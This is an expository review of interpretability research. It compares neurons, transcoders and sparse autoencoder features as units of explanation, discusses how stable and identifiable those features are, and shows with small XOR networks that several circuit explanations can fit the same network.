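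The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, which is why Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected that its unusual axes came from the training procedure, Adam. Adam can favour particular axes because it rescales each weight's gradient separately. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 1). Ordinary gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to these numbers, but Adam's first step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, let Adam take its first step and rotate back, the step is proportional to (1, 0) instead. Rotating the coordinates would not change the direction of an ordinary gradient descent step.

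### How special are the axes of the residual stream?

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested whether the axes of the residual stream are meaningful in 12 language models from six families. Each model read 627 sentences. For every coordinate in a second model, they found the coordinate in the first whose activity correlated with it most strongly, then measured that correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this while gradually rotating the first model's activations, from no rotation to a completely random one. Rotation preserves the distances between sentences, so any change in the correlation must come from the axes.

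With Pythia-160M as the reference model, the average correlation was 0.27 along the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The correlation after rotation is well above zero because the test picks the best match from hundreds of candidates and because the models represent many of the sentences similarly. Matching Pythia-160M with a copy trained from another seed gave a higher correlation, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other pairs.

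De Varda and colleagues then replaced the second model with two other kinds of target. One was brain activity, recorded by fMRI while people read the same sentences. The other was a set of linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly a word evokes each of the senses.

| What the axes were matched to | Native correlation minus correlation after random rotation | Cases in which the native axes did better |
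| --- | --- | --- |
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 pairs |
| Brain activity, first set of sentences | 0.011 (0.065 against 0.054) | 12 of 12 models |
| Brain activity, second set of sentences | 0.019 (0.071 against 0.052) | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 models |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 models |
| Correct categories, such as caterpillars and insects | 0.046 | 10 of 12 models |
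| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 models |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 models |

If the native axes were an arbitrary choice, they would do worse than a rotated set about half the time, and the probability of their doing better in all twelve model pairs would be about 1 in 4,000. The pairs are not fully independent because they all include Pythia-160M, but the native axes also did better on average for every other target. This consistency is evidence that the effect is real, but the small gap means that most of the agreement between models does not depend on the axes.

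De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best matches. On held-out data it beat the native axes for every model and every target, by a large margin except in the brain comparison. No rotation could have improved on fully canonical axes, so they call the native axes "partially canonical". The size of the improvement is not very surprising for the linguistic properties, because there were only a couple of dozen of them and hundreds of axes, so a rotation could align a separate axis with each one. Indeed, a single rotation fitted to all the tasks at once did about as well as separate rotations.

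The preference for native axes develops during training. In comparisons between Pythia models that differed only in seed and data order, the gap between native and rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training (not statistically significant) and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after the first fifth of training. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam may cause some residual axes to receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons, and so to respond to the same things as those neurons. They also found that a linear readout of the linguistic properties relied on fewer coordinates in the native basis than in any of the rotated ones they tried.

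But transformers don't seem to need these axes. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, drew a random basis before training began and penalised a 12-layer transformer for correlations between its coordinates in that basis. The model adopted the basis in its earlier layers and did as well as usual on language tests. This suggests that the native axes of the residual stream owe their slight advantage to how networks are trained rather than to anything the task requires. It doesn't show that any basis can become as interpretable as any other, because uncorrelated coordinates don't guarantee one meaningful feature per axis.

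### The return to MLP neurons

In 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up too early on neurons inside the MLP, where the architecture favours them. The most ambitious claim came in October from Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who had also started the project behind the 1.7% figure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

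Cammarata's disagreement with the superposition account is mainly about why a neuron responds to several things. If a network packs features together only because they rarely interfere, it could have packed them in many other ways, and we learn almost nothing from a neuron's particular mixture. Cammarata thinks most mixtures develop from a single concept. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it combined unrelated things.

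When a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that unrelated features will share neurons, while Cammarata's account predicts that neurons will represent broader concepts. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image network InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car where large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Changing only the architecture, with the same size and training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, where earlier researchers had found almost none. This is good evidence that some famous examples of polysemantic neurons were products of an old architecture. It is less informative about language models, and Cammarata describes the essay's audits of those as preliminary.

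A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

A result like this depends on the basis. If we rotated a long list of activations at random, its values would resemble draws from a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% by magnitude would contain only about 38% of its squared length. Deleting the rest would probably do far more damage than in the neuron basis. This calculation doesn't measure prediction error, but it shows why sparsity counts in favour of neurons.

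Tigges and colleagues next had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions for a disabled neuron's activations repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

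These results are impressive for descriptions of neurons, but they don't by themselves show that neurons are better than other directions. Random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron is described as responding to Colorado, the passages that activate it are easy to tell apart from passages that never mention the state. A random direction might also have a description that passes this test. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons do within circuits, but they don't state their headline figures relative to those baselines.

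Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined neurons' outputs instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in passages about two otherwise unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John". Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

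Shone and Dunlap interpreted neurons' outputs with the J-lens, which translates a vector at an intermediate layer into related words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages over many positions in text, and that some of these positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on how well the lens works, and also on looking for concepts that single words can express.

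### What counts as one job?

The "John" neuron has two jobs if we count the topics that activate it, but one if we count its effects on the output. Some of the apparent progress since the 1.7% result may come from this switch from topics to effects, alongside better tools and newer models. Tigges and colleagues defend the switch by arguing that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic depends on what one chooses to treat as a single concept, so they classify neurons mainly by their role in the computation. By that criterion, most neurons have a single or clearly dominant role, although some remain polysemantic. For instance, one neuron that usually deals with Colorado has a rare second role for "tornado".

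The count also depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic*, which responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Under a strict threshold the neuron counts as representing only the ship, but under a loose one it represents several related subjects. Cammarata accepts that the 90% figure changes with the threshold and the definition of "one thing", but thinks the important question is whether the things that share a neuron belong together, not the exact number. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, but it makes the claim harder to test, because someone looking for a connection between two subjects can often find one.

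The 2.9% result matters because ignoring weak activations is more defensible if they hardly affect the model. The critique *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) accepts this measure of sparsity and applies it to 23 open models. In each of four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

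Even if every neuron were easy to describe, a full account of how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts one token would then involve hundreds of thousands of descriptions. The comparison is somewhat harsh on large models, because they make smaller errors to begin with, so 2.9% of their error is a stricter limit. Inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert's neurons raises the share kept in their model from 7.8% to about 18%, or to 12% if all the neurons are ranked together. The model is still sparse by that measure.

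Selectivity is also harder to interpret in mixture-of-experts models, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the model sends to that expert. If those tokens are alike, the neurons will look selective whatever they compute. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the model's sorting of tokens with a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before. This suggests much of the selectivity comes from the sorting. The test did not include the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim directly.

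The choice of text is a problem for any description based on examples. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the descriptions would still hold for nonsense, malicious prompts, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. People most need an explanation in these situations, because the model may do something new. The post suggests checking whether an explanation of the model predicts its behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

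Shone and Dunlap's approach avoids part of this objection, because the vector that a neuron writes is a set of weights that stays the same for every text. But the neuron's activation still depends on the text, and a neuron that has only promoted the word "John" in ordinary prose might become active for a different reason in a malicious prompt. The objection applies more strongly to the work of Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues, because they rely more on examples of when neurons are active.

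### Neurons against learned directions

Neurons should at least outperform random directions, but a researcher choosing an interpretability method is more likely to compare them with directions that a second network has learned, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model produces its output.

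Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, which are related to SAEs. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using a few active features. To make the comparison fair, they kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero.

| Test | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Do a unit's strongest activations share a theme? | Neurons and transcoder features score about the same |
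| Do activations sampled from the unit's full range share a theme? | Transcoder features do better |
| Can a few units detect a given concept? (113 standard tasks) | Neurons match or beat transcoders on average in every model |
| Does a unit respond to one particular two-word phrase? | Transcoder features do for 76% of phrases, neurons for almost none |
| Does the model make the same predictions if the active units replace the MLP? | Neurons do better, after training a linear correction |
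| How accurately do the active units rebuild the MLP's output? | Transcoders do better |

The last two results are compatible because they measure different things. Transcoders reproduce more of the MLP's output, but some of what they add makes no difference to the model's predictions. This favours neurons for someone who wants to know how a model reaches its answer. Someone looking for a narrow concept, such as a particular phrase, would do better with a transcoder. The gap may be smaller in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, one such model, neurons matched 20% of the phrases.

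Practical tests have given similarly mixed results. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using a neuron's output vector to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using vectors found by training.

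Shabalin and Piotrowski's strongest evidence for neurons is that transcoders often learn features that match individual neurons. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if both the direction it reads and the direction it writes have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of one MLP neuron. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost never come close to that. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late layers. The early layers of two models they examined closely had hardly any.

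A transcoder is trained only on an MLP's inputs and outputs, so it need not use the same directions as the neurons. But the MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so there is good reason to expect a network trained to reproduce that sum to recover its terms. The match is therefore stronger evidence that an MLP computes in terms of neurons than that people can best understand it in those terms.

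Neuron features are also much more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of five sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, using different seeds. By their counts, between 89% and 94% of neuron features had a close match in a transcoder trained with another seed. Among the other features, the share with a match fell from about 9% in the smallest transcoder to about 1% in the largest. They conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP. That is slightly too strong, because about half of the recurring features in the largest transcoder (some 11,500 of 22,000) were not neuron features.

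## Do sparse autoencoders find one set of features or one of many?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find one of many possible sets of features, but the sets overlap. Features that are often active tend to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE with another seed or a larger dictionary, while rarer ones often don't. Imperfect training causes some of this variation, but some would remain even with perfect training, because different sets of features can add up to the same activation.

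### What an SAE computes

An SAE's encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc).

The result f(x), called the code, lists the features' strengths. In the decoder, the features' directions are the columns of W_dec:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the main part of the training loss as

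‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises codes that are not sparse, often by adding up the strengths of all the features (an L1 penalty). λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. Many newer SAEs instead use TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct an activation in infinitely many ways, and reconstruction error alone does not favor any of them. Sparsity is meant to pick one out. If a network stores many features in superposition but uses only a few for each input, a code with few active features is more likely to be right. However, *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if two features always occur together, no method that relies on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

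### Three directions in a plane

Suppose a dictionary contains three directions of length 1, at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees:

a = (1, 0), b = (0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, 0.87).

Since a + c = b, the activation (0.5, 0.87) can be described as one feature, b, or as two features, a and c. Sparsity favours b. But if the network represents "blue" with a and "square" with c, then b means "blue square", and the sparser code has merged two features into one.

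Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes to explain why this can happen in larger dictionaries. With three colours and three shapes, six features are enough to describe every object, with two features active for each. A dictionary with room for nine features can have one for each combination, so only one is active for each object. This lowers the sparsity penalty, although the nine features carry no new information.

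Sometimes both codes are equally sparse, as with the activation (3, 1) earlier. Here, (1.5, 0.87) equals both a + b and 2a + c. An L1 penalty would be lower for a + b, whose strengths add up to 2 instead of 3, but a TopK rule with k = 2 allows both.

The classical condition for a unique code uses a number called the spark. The spark of a dictionary D is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which some direction is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, no two directions are parallel but all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Let m be the largest number of features that may be active at once. If

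spark(D) > 2m,

then no activation has two different codes with at most m active features each. To see why, suppose there were two such codes and subtract one from the other. The difference has at most 2m nonzero entries, and the decoder turns it into zero, so some set of at most 2m directions would have to be dependent. The three directions meet the condition for m = 1 but not for m = 2.

Any d + 1 directions in a d-dimensional space are dependent, so the condition can hold only if m is at most d/2. This is not very restrictive, since GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions and researchers often let 30 to 80 features be active at once. Random dictionaries of suitable size meet the condition with high probability, but researchers can rarely guarantee it for a trained SAE. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* that calculating the spark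 is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for a dictionary of thousands of directions.

The condition also applies only to exact reconstructions. If we tilt b slightly out of the plane, the three directions become independent and every exact code is unique. But a + c is still almost equal to b, so an SAE with small reconstruction errors could use either b or a + c. Real SAEs have much larger errors, often 10% or more of the variance.

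The spark condition makes codes unique for a given dictionary, but an SAE also has to learn its dictionary. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem that covers this case. If two dictionaries meet the condition and both exactly rebuild a sufficiently varied set of activations using k features per activation, they are the same apart from the order and scale of their features. The theorem assumes a set whose size is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For 64 active features out of 16,384, this is more than 10³⁶⁰ activations, while a typical training run uses around a billion. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

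Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages the spark condition. They prove that the condition holds if decoding any k-sparse code and then encoding the result returns the original code. But they only assume that trained SAEs have this property.

### Changing only the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the two SAEs' features one to one by cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

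SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, while SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Even among nine of the smaller SAEs, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who trained only one of the other SAEs would have missed it.

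Song and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion. They reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, also on Pythia-160M, but they made different choices at almost every step:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | Sixth MLP | Residual stream, layer 8 |
| Features in the dictionary | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
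| Training settings | One default configuration | Those that gave the highest consistency |
| Score | Share of features with a close match in both encoder and decoder | Average similarity of matched decoder directions |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

The two results are on different scales, since an average similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features recur. But some of the difference is probably real. In Song and colleagues' comparison, 83% of matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agree more. Choosing the settings for consistency presumably helped too.

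Based on both studies, we would expect disagreement mainly among rare features. Song and colleagues found that average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most frequent. Matched features that were more similar also tended to have more similar explanations. A language model rated how alike the explanations were on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average was 8.3 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

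The studies disagree about which type of SAE is more reproducible. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the opposite. Song and colleagues attribute the low score of their L1 SAEs partly to many rarely active features. A later and larger study supports Paulo and Belrose, but also finds that the L1 SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately.

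### What the unstable features have in common

That study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and counted how many of the other runs contained a close match for each feature. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were "stable", meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were "unstable", meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

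| Type of SAE | Average number of active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Longer training helped only up to a point. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

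To find out which features matter, they disabled random sets of stable and unstable ones, with four times as many unstable features because those are active less than half as often. Disabling stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, so stable features contribute most of the useful information. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter a great deal for a few unusual inputs. According to automatically generated explanations, unstable features more often responded to spelling, capitalisation or punctuation, and stable ones to phrases and broader meanings.

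Together, the unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and roughly the same dimensions in every run, so they were not just noise. The main directions of one run's unstable features closely approximated the unstable features of other runs. This suggests that different runs divide up the same region of activation space in different ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that this can happen. They trained SAEs on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane, like the three directions in the earlier example. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. A feature from the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself.

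The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Its unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the full space, or more than 450 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two random subspaces with 60% of the dimensions would also overlap a lot. The match between runs seems closer than chance would give, but it doesn't isolate a subspace as simple as a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have shown one way instability can arise, not that every unstable feature arises this way.

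Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest why several features might share a subspace. Some concepts vary continuously, and language models represent them along curves or curved surfaces (manifolds). The days of the week, for example, lie around a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with several features, each active on one stretch of it, but nothing determines where one stretch ends and the next begins. Two training runs can therefore divide the circle at different points and reconstruct it equally well.

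If this is right, researchers should look for groups of features. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that are active together unusually often or unusually rarely, since features for different stretches of one curve are seldom active at the same time. On artificial data, this recovered the original curves and surfaces. In real SAEs the groups were messier because some features responded to several parts of a curve and others duplicated one another, so the researchers describe the method as unreliable.

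### Changing the size of the dictionary

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide further). They took SAEs of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2 and added features from a larger one to a smaller one, which they call stitching. Adding a feature usually made the reconstruction worse if the smaller SAE already had a similar one, because the same information was then counted twice. Otherwise, the reconstruction usually improved.

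For instance, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", while the closest features in an SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also did markedly worse on text where the "make sure" feature was active. Smaller SAEs are therefore incomplete, and the researchers could keep finding new features by using larger ones.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tested whether SAE features are atomic by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler directions. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with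 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that many SAE features have meaningful parts, but it doesn't show that the network builds them from those parts. A network could have a separate feature for Einstein that lies close to its features for Germany and science because the topics are related. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variation in the directions.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that atomic features exist. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most K features from a well-behaved dictionary, and that every set of K features occurs together in sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other well-behaved dictionary can describe every activation exactly using fewer than K features each. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active features for some inputs.

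The coloured shapes don't meet these assumptions, because no object is both entirely blue and entirely red. This is why the nine combined features can replace the original six without needing more active features. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how freely a language model's features combine, which is an empirical question.

A further theorem predicts that SAEs with suitable sparsity recover the most common features first and keep them as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different data sets, 26–59% of directions matched, compared with a median of 1% for principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation.

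They also found that some features disappear in medium-sized SAEs and return in larger ones. A feature for words starting with "a" split into narrower features, such as one for words starting with "ab", and then reappeared. This didn't happen when they allowed the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. Some of the splitting that earlier researchers observed may therefore have come from allowing too few active features.

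These results are compatible with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found in large dictionaries. Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or just over 2% of the largest dictionary. A dictionary can have a stable core of common features and many rarer ones that change from run to run. Peng and colleagues also studied finished embeddings, which may be more orderly than the activations inside a language model.

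### SAEs designed to agree

Wang and colleagues tried to make SAEs more consistent by giving their features a fixed order. An ordinary SAE works equally well however its features are arranged. In an ordered SAE, the encoder first selects the m strongest features. The training procedure then keeps only those in the first ℓ positions of the dictionary and measures the error in reconstructing the activation from them, averaged over many values of ℓ. This step never discards the feature in position 1, so training tends to put the most useful feature there and less useful ones further down.

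Wang and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions this design recovers the true features in order of frequency. But one of those conditions, spark(D) > 2m, already assumes that the features are unique, so the theorem only establishes their order. On the language model Gemma-2 2B, roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 of 4,096 features were more consistent than in a comparable design without a strict order, but average consistency over the whole dictionary was lower.

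*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes three changes to a TopK SAE, one after another:

1. It allows negative strengths and keeps the k features with the largest absolute values. A standard SAE often spends two features on opposite directions, because it can't subtract either of them.
2. It adds a penalty when features that compete to explain the same activation point in similar directions. For each input, the penalty covers the 2k strongest candidates and is smallest when they are all perpendicular. This is a practical substitute for the spark condition that also allows for small reconstruction errors.
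3. It replaces the single encoding step with five. Each step revises the code using the one before, which helps the encoder choose between overlapping features.

The third change is to measure how much the active features overlap, as well as comparing dictionaries. Even if two SAEs have identical dictionaries, their encoders can use different features to represent the same activation, as with a + b and 2a + c. The paper calculates the overlap by dividing the number of features active in both SAEs by the number active in at least one.

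On artificial data, the three changes together raised the similarity of the dictionaries from 0.61 to 0.999 and the overlap of active features from 0.11 to 0.997. These data included negative strengths, which put the standard SAE at a disadvantage. The results on Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2 were much less impressive:

| SAE | Pythia: similarity of dictionaries | Pythia: overlap of active features | DINOv2: similarity of dictionaries | DINOv2: overlap of active features |
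| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative strengths | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With five encoding steps as well | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Separate training runs of the full design agreed with each other less than runs of a standard SAE did, although the full design reconstructed the activations most accurately. The paper attributes the disagreement to the difficulty of training the design. Another possibility is that real activations are not exact sums of a few features, in which case better training wouldn't lead to a single set of features. The paper's theorem guarantees near-agreement only when the reconstruction error is small, and the error on Pythia was 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the simpler artificial data.

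Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several SAE training runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. However, this method requires training several SAEs first.

### Does agreement show that the features are real?

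Agreement between runs is easy to measure, but most researchers want to know whether an SAE has found the features that the network itself uses. Artificial data make it possible to compare the two, because the true features are known. Each score below is an average similarity after matching:

| Experiment | Agreement between runs | Match with the true features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues: 160 learned features, 80 true ones | 0.77 | 0.95 |
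| Song and colleagues: 80 learned features, 800 true ones | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues: ordinary SAE, 100 of each | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Wang and colleagues: ordered SAE, 100 of each | 0.66 | 0.81 |

In the first experiment, the SAEs had found the true features but filled the rest of their dictionaries differently, so their low agreement made them look worse than they were. The ordinary SAEs in the third row agreed with one another more than with the true features, so they shared some mistakes. Shared mistakes are expected if the training objective favours the wrong answer, as it does when sparsity rewards a feature for "blue square". PCA is an extreme case because it gives the same directions every time on the same data, but that is no reason to think the network uses them.

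Interventions provide more direct evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends checking whether disabling a feature removes its concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether the feature affects anything else. A feature that passes these tests is a good way to influence the model's behaviour.

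But SAEs with different features can perform similarly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B. In one pair, only 2% of features had a close match in both encoder and decoder. Yet the two SAEs scored about the same on a test of whether disabling the features for one category leaves other categories unaffected. With 50 million activations, the share of matched features rose to 29%, while the reconstruction was already close to that of the largest run.

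The evidence for individual features is strongest for the common ones. They reappear across seeds, dictionary sizes and sometimes data sets, and the stable ones account for most of what an SAE contributes to a model's predictions. This makes them good candidates for features of the network, though it doesn't prove that the network uses them as separate units. For many of the unstable features, there is better evidence for the subspace they share than for any one direction in it. For continuous concepts, the curve within that subspace may be the more natural unit.

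Nobody has shown that a complete list of atomic features exists for a language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* advises researchers to report how stable a sparse autoencoder's features are across random seeds.

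## Can several algorithms be correct explanations of the same network?

To understand how a network uses the features it encodes, we need to know the algorithm that turns its input into its output. Several algorithms can pass the usual tests on a single network, and more than one can be correct, because networks contain redundant paths and because we can describe the same computation in more or less detail. But many of the competing algorithms pass only because the tests are too easy.

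### Circuit error and interchange interventions

Méloux and colleagues define a mechanistic explanation as an algorithm plus its location in the network. For XOR, an explanation must include both an algorithm, such as "compute a OR b, then rule out a AND b", and which neurons represent a OR b and which represent a AND b.

Researchers who start with the location look for a circuit that behaves like the full network, then work out what its neurons compute. They score the circuit by its error, the share of inputs for which its output differs from the full network's. Researchers who start with the algorithm look for activations that behave like its variables. They test a candidate with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and replace one internal value in the base run with its value from the source run. They then make the same swap in the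 algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Take a network with two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1). Its output is h₁ − 2h₂, and anything above 0.5 counts as 1. This computes XOR:

| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
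| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We hypothesize that the network computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), with h₁ holding the OR and h₂ the AND. Let the base be (1, 1) and the source (0, 1). If we replace h₂ = 1 with the source's 0, the network's output becomes 2, which counts as 1. In the algorithm, the OR stays at 1 and the AND changes from 1 to 0, so the output is also 1. The network and the algorithm also give the same output for every other swap, so the IIA is 1.

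The other formula, (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), gives the same outputs but fails here. The inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden activations, so no part of the layer can encode a AND NOT b, which has a different value for each input. Interchange interventions can therefore rule out an algorithm even if all its outputs are correct.

### Counting the explanations of XOR

Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to try every circuit. They interpreted each circuit layer by layer. For each neuron, they listed every way to divide its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1, consistent with their interpretation of the earlier neurons.

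The neuron h₁ above can be read in several ways. Its values are 0, 1, 1 and 2. A cut between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and a cut between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. In total, the 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent readings. This is an undercount, because the search did not consider gates spread over several neurons.

Starting from the algorithm, Méloux and colleagues found a total of 159 mappings with an IIA of 1 for the two XOR formulas, not counting any mapping contained in another. The test could not distinguish between the formulas here, although it could in the two-neuron network.

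They then repeated the search on many networks trained to compute various logic gates. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect mapping. The counts of circuit readings are again too low, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

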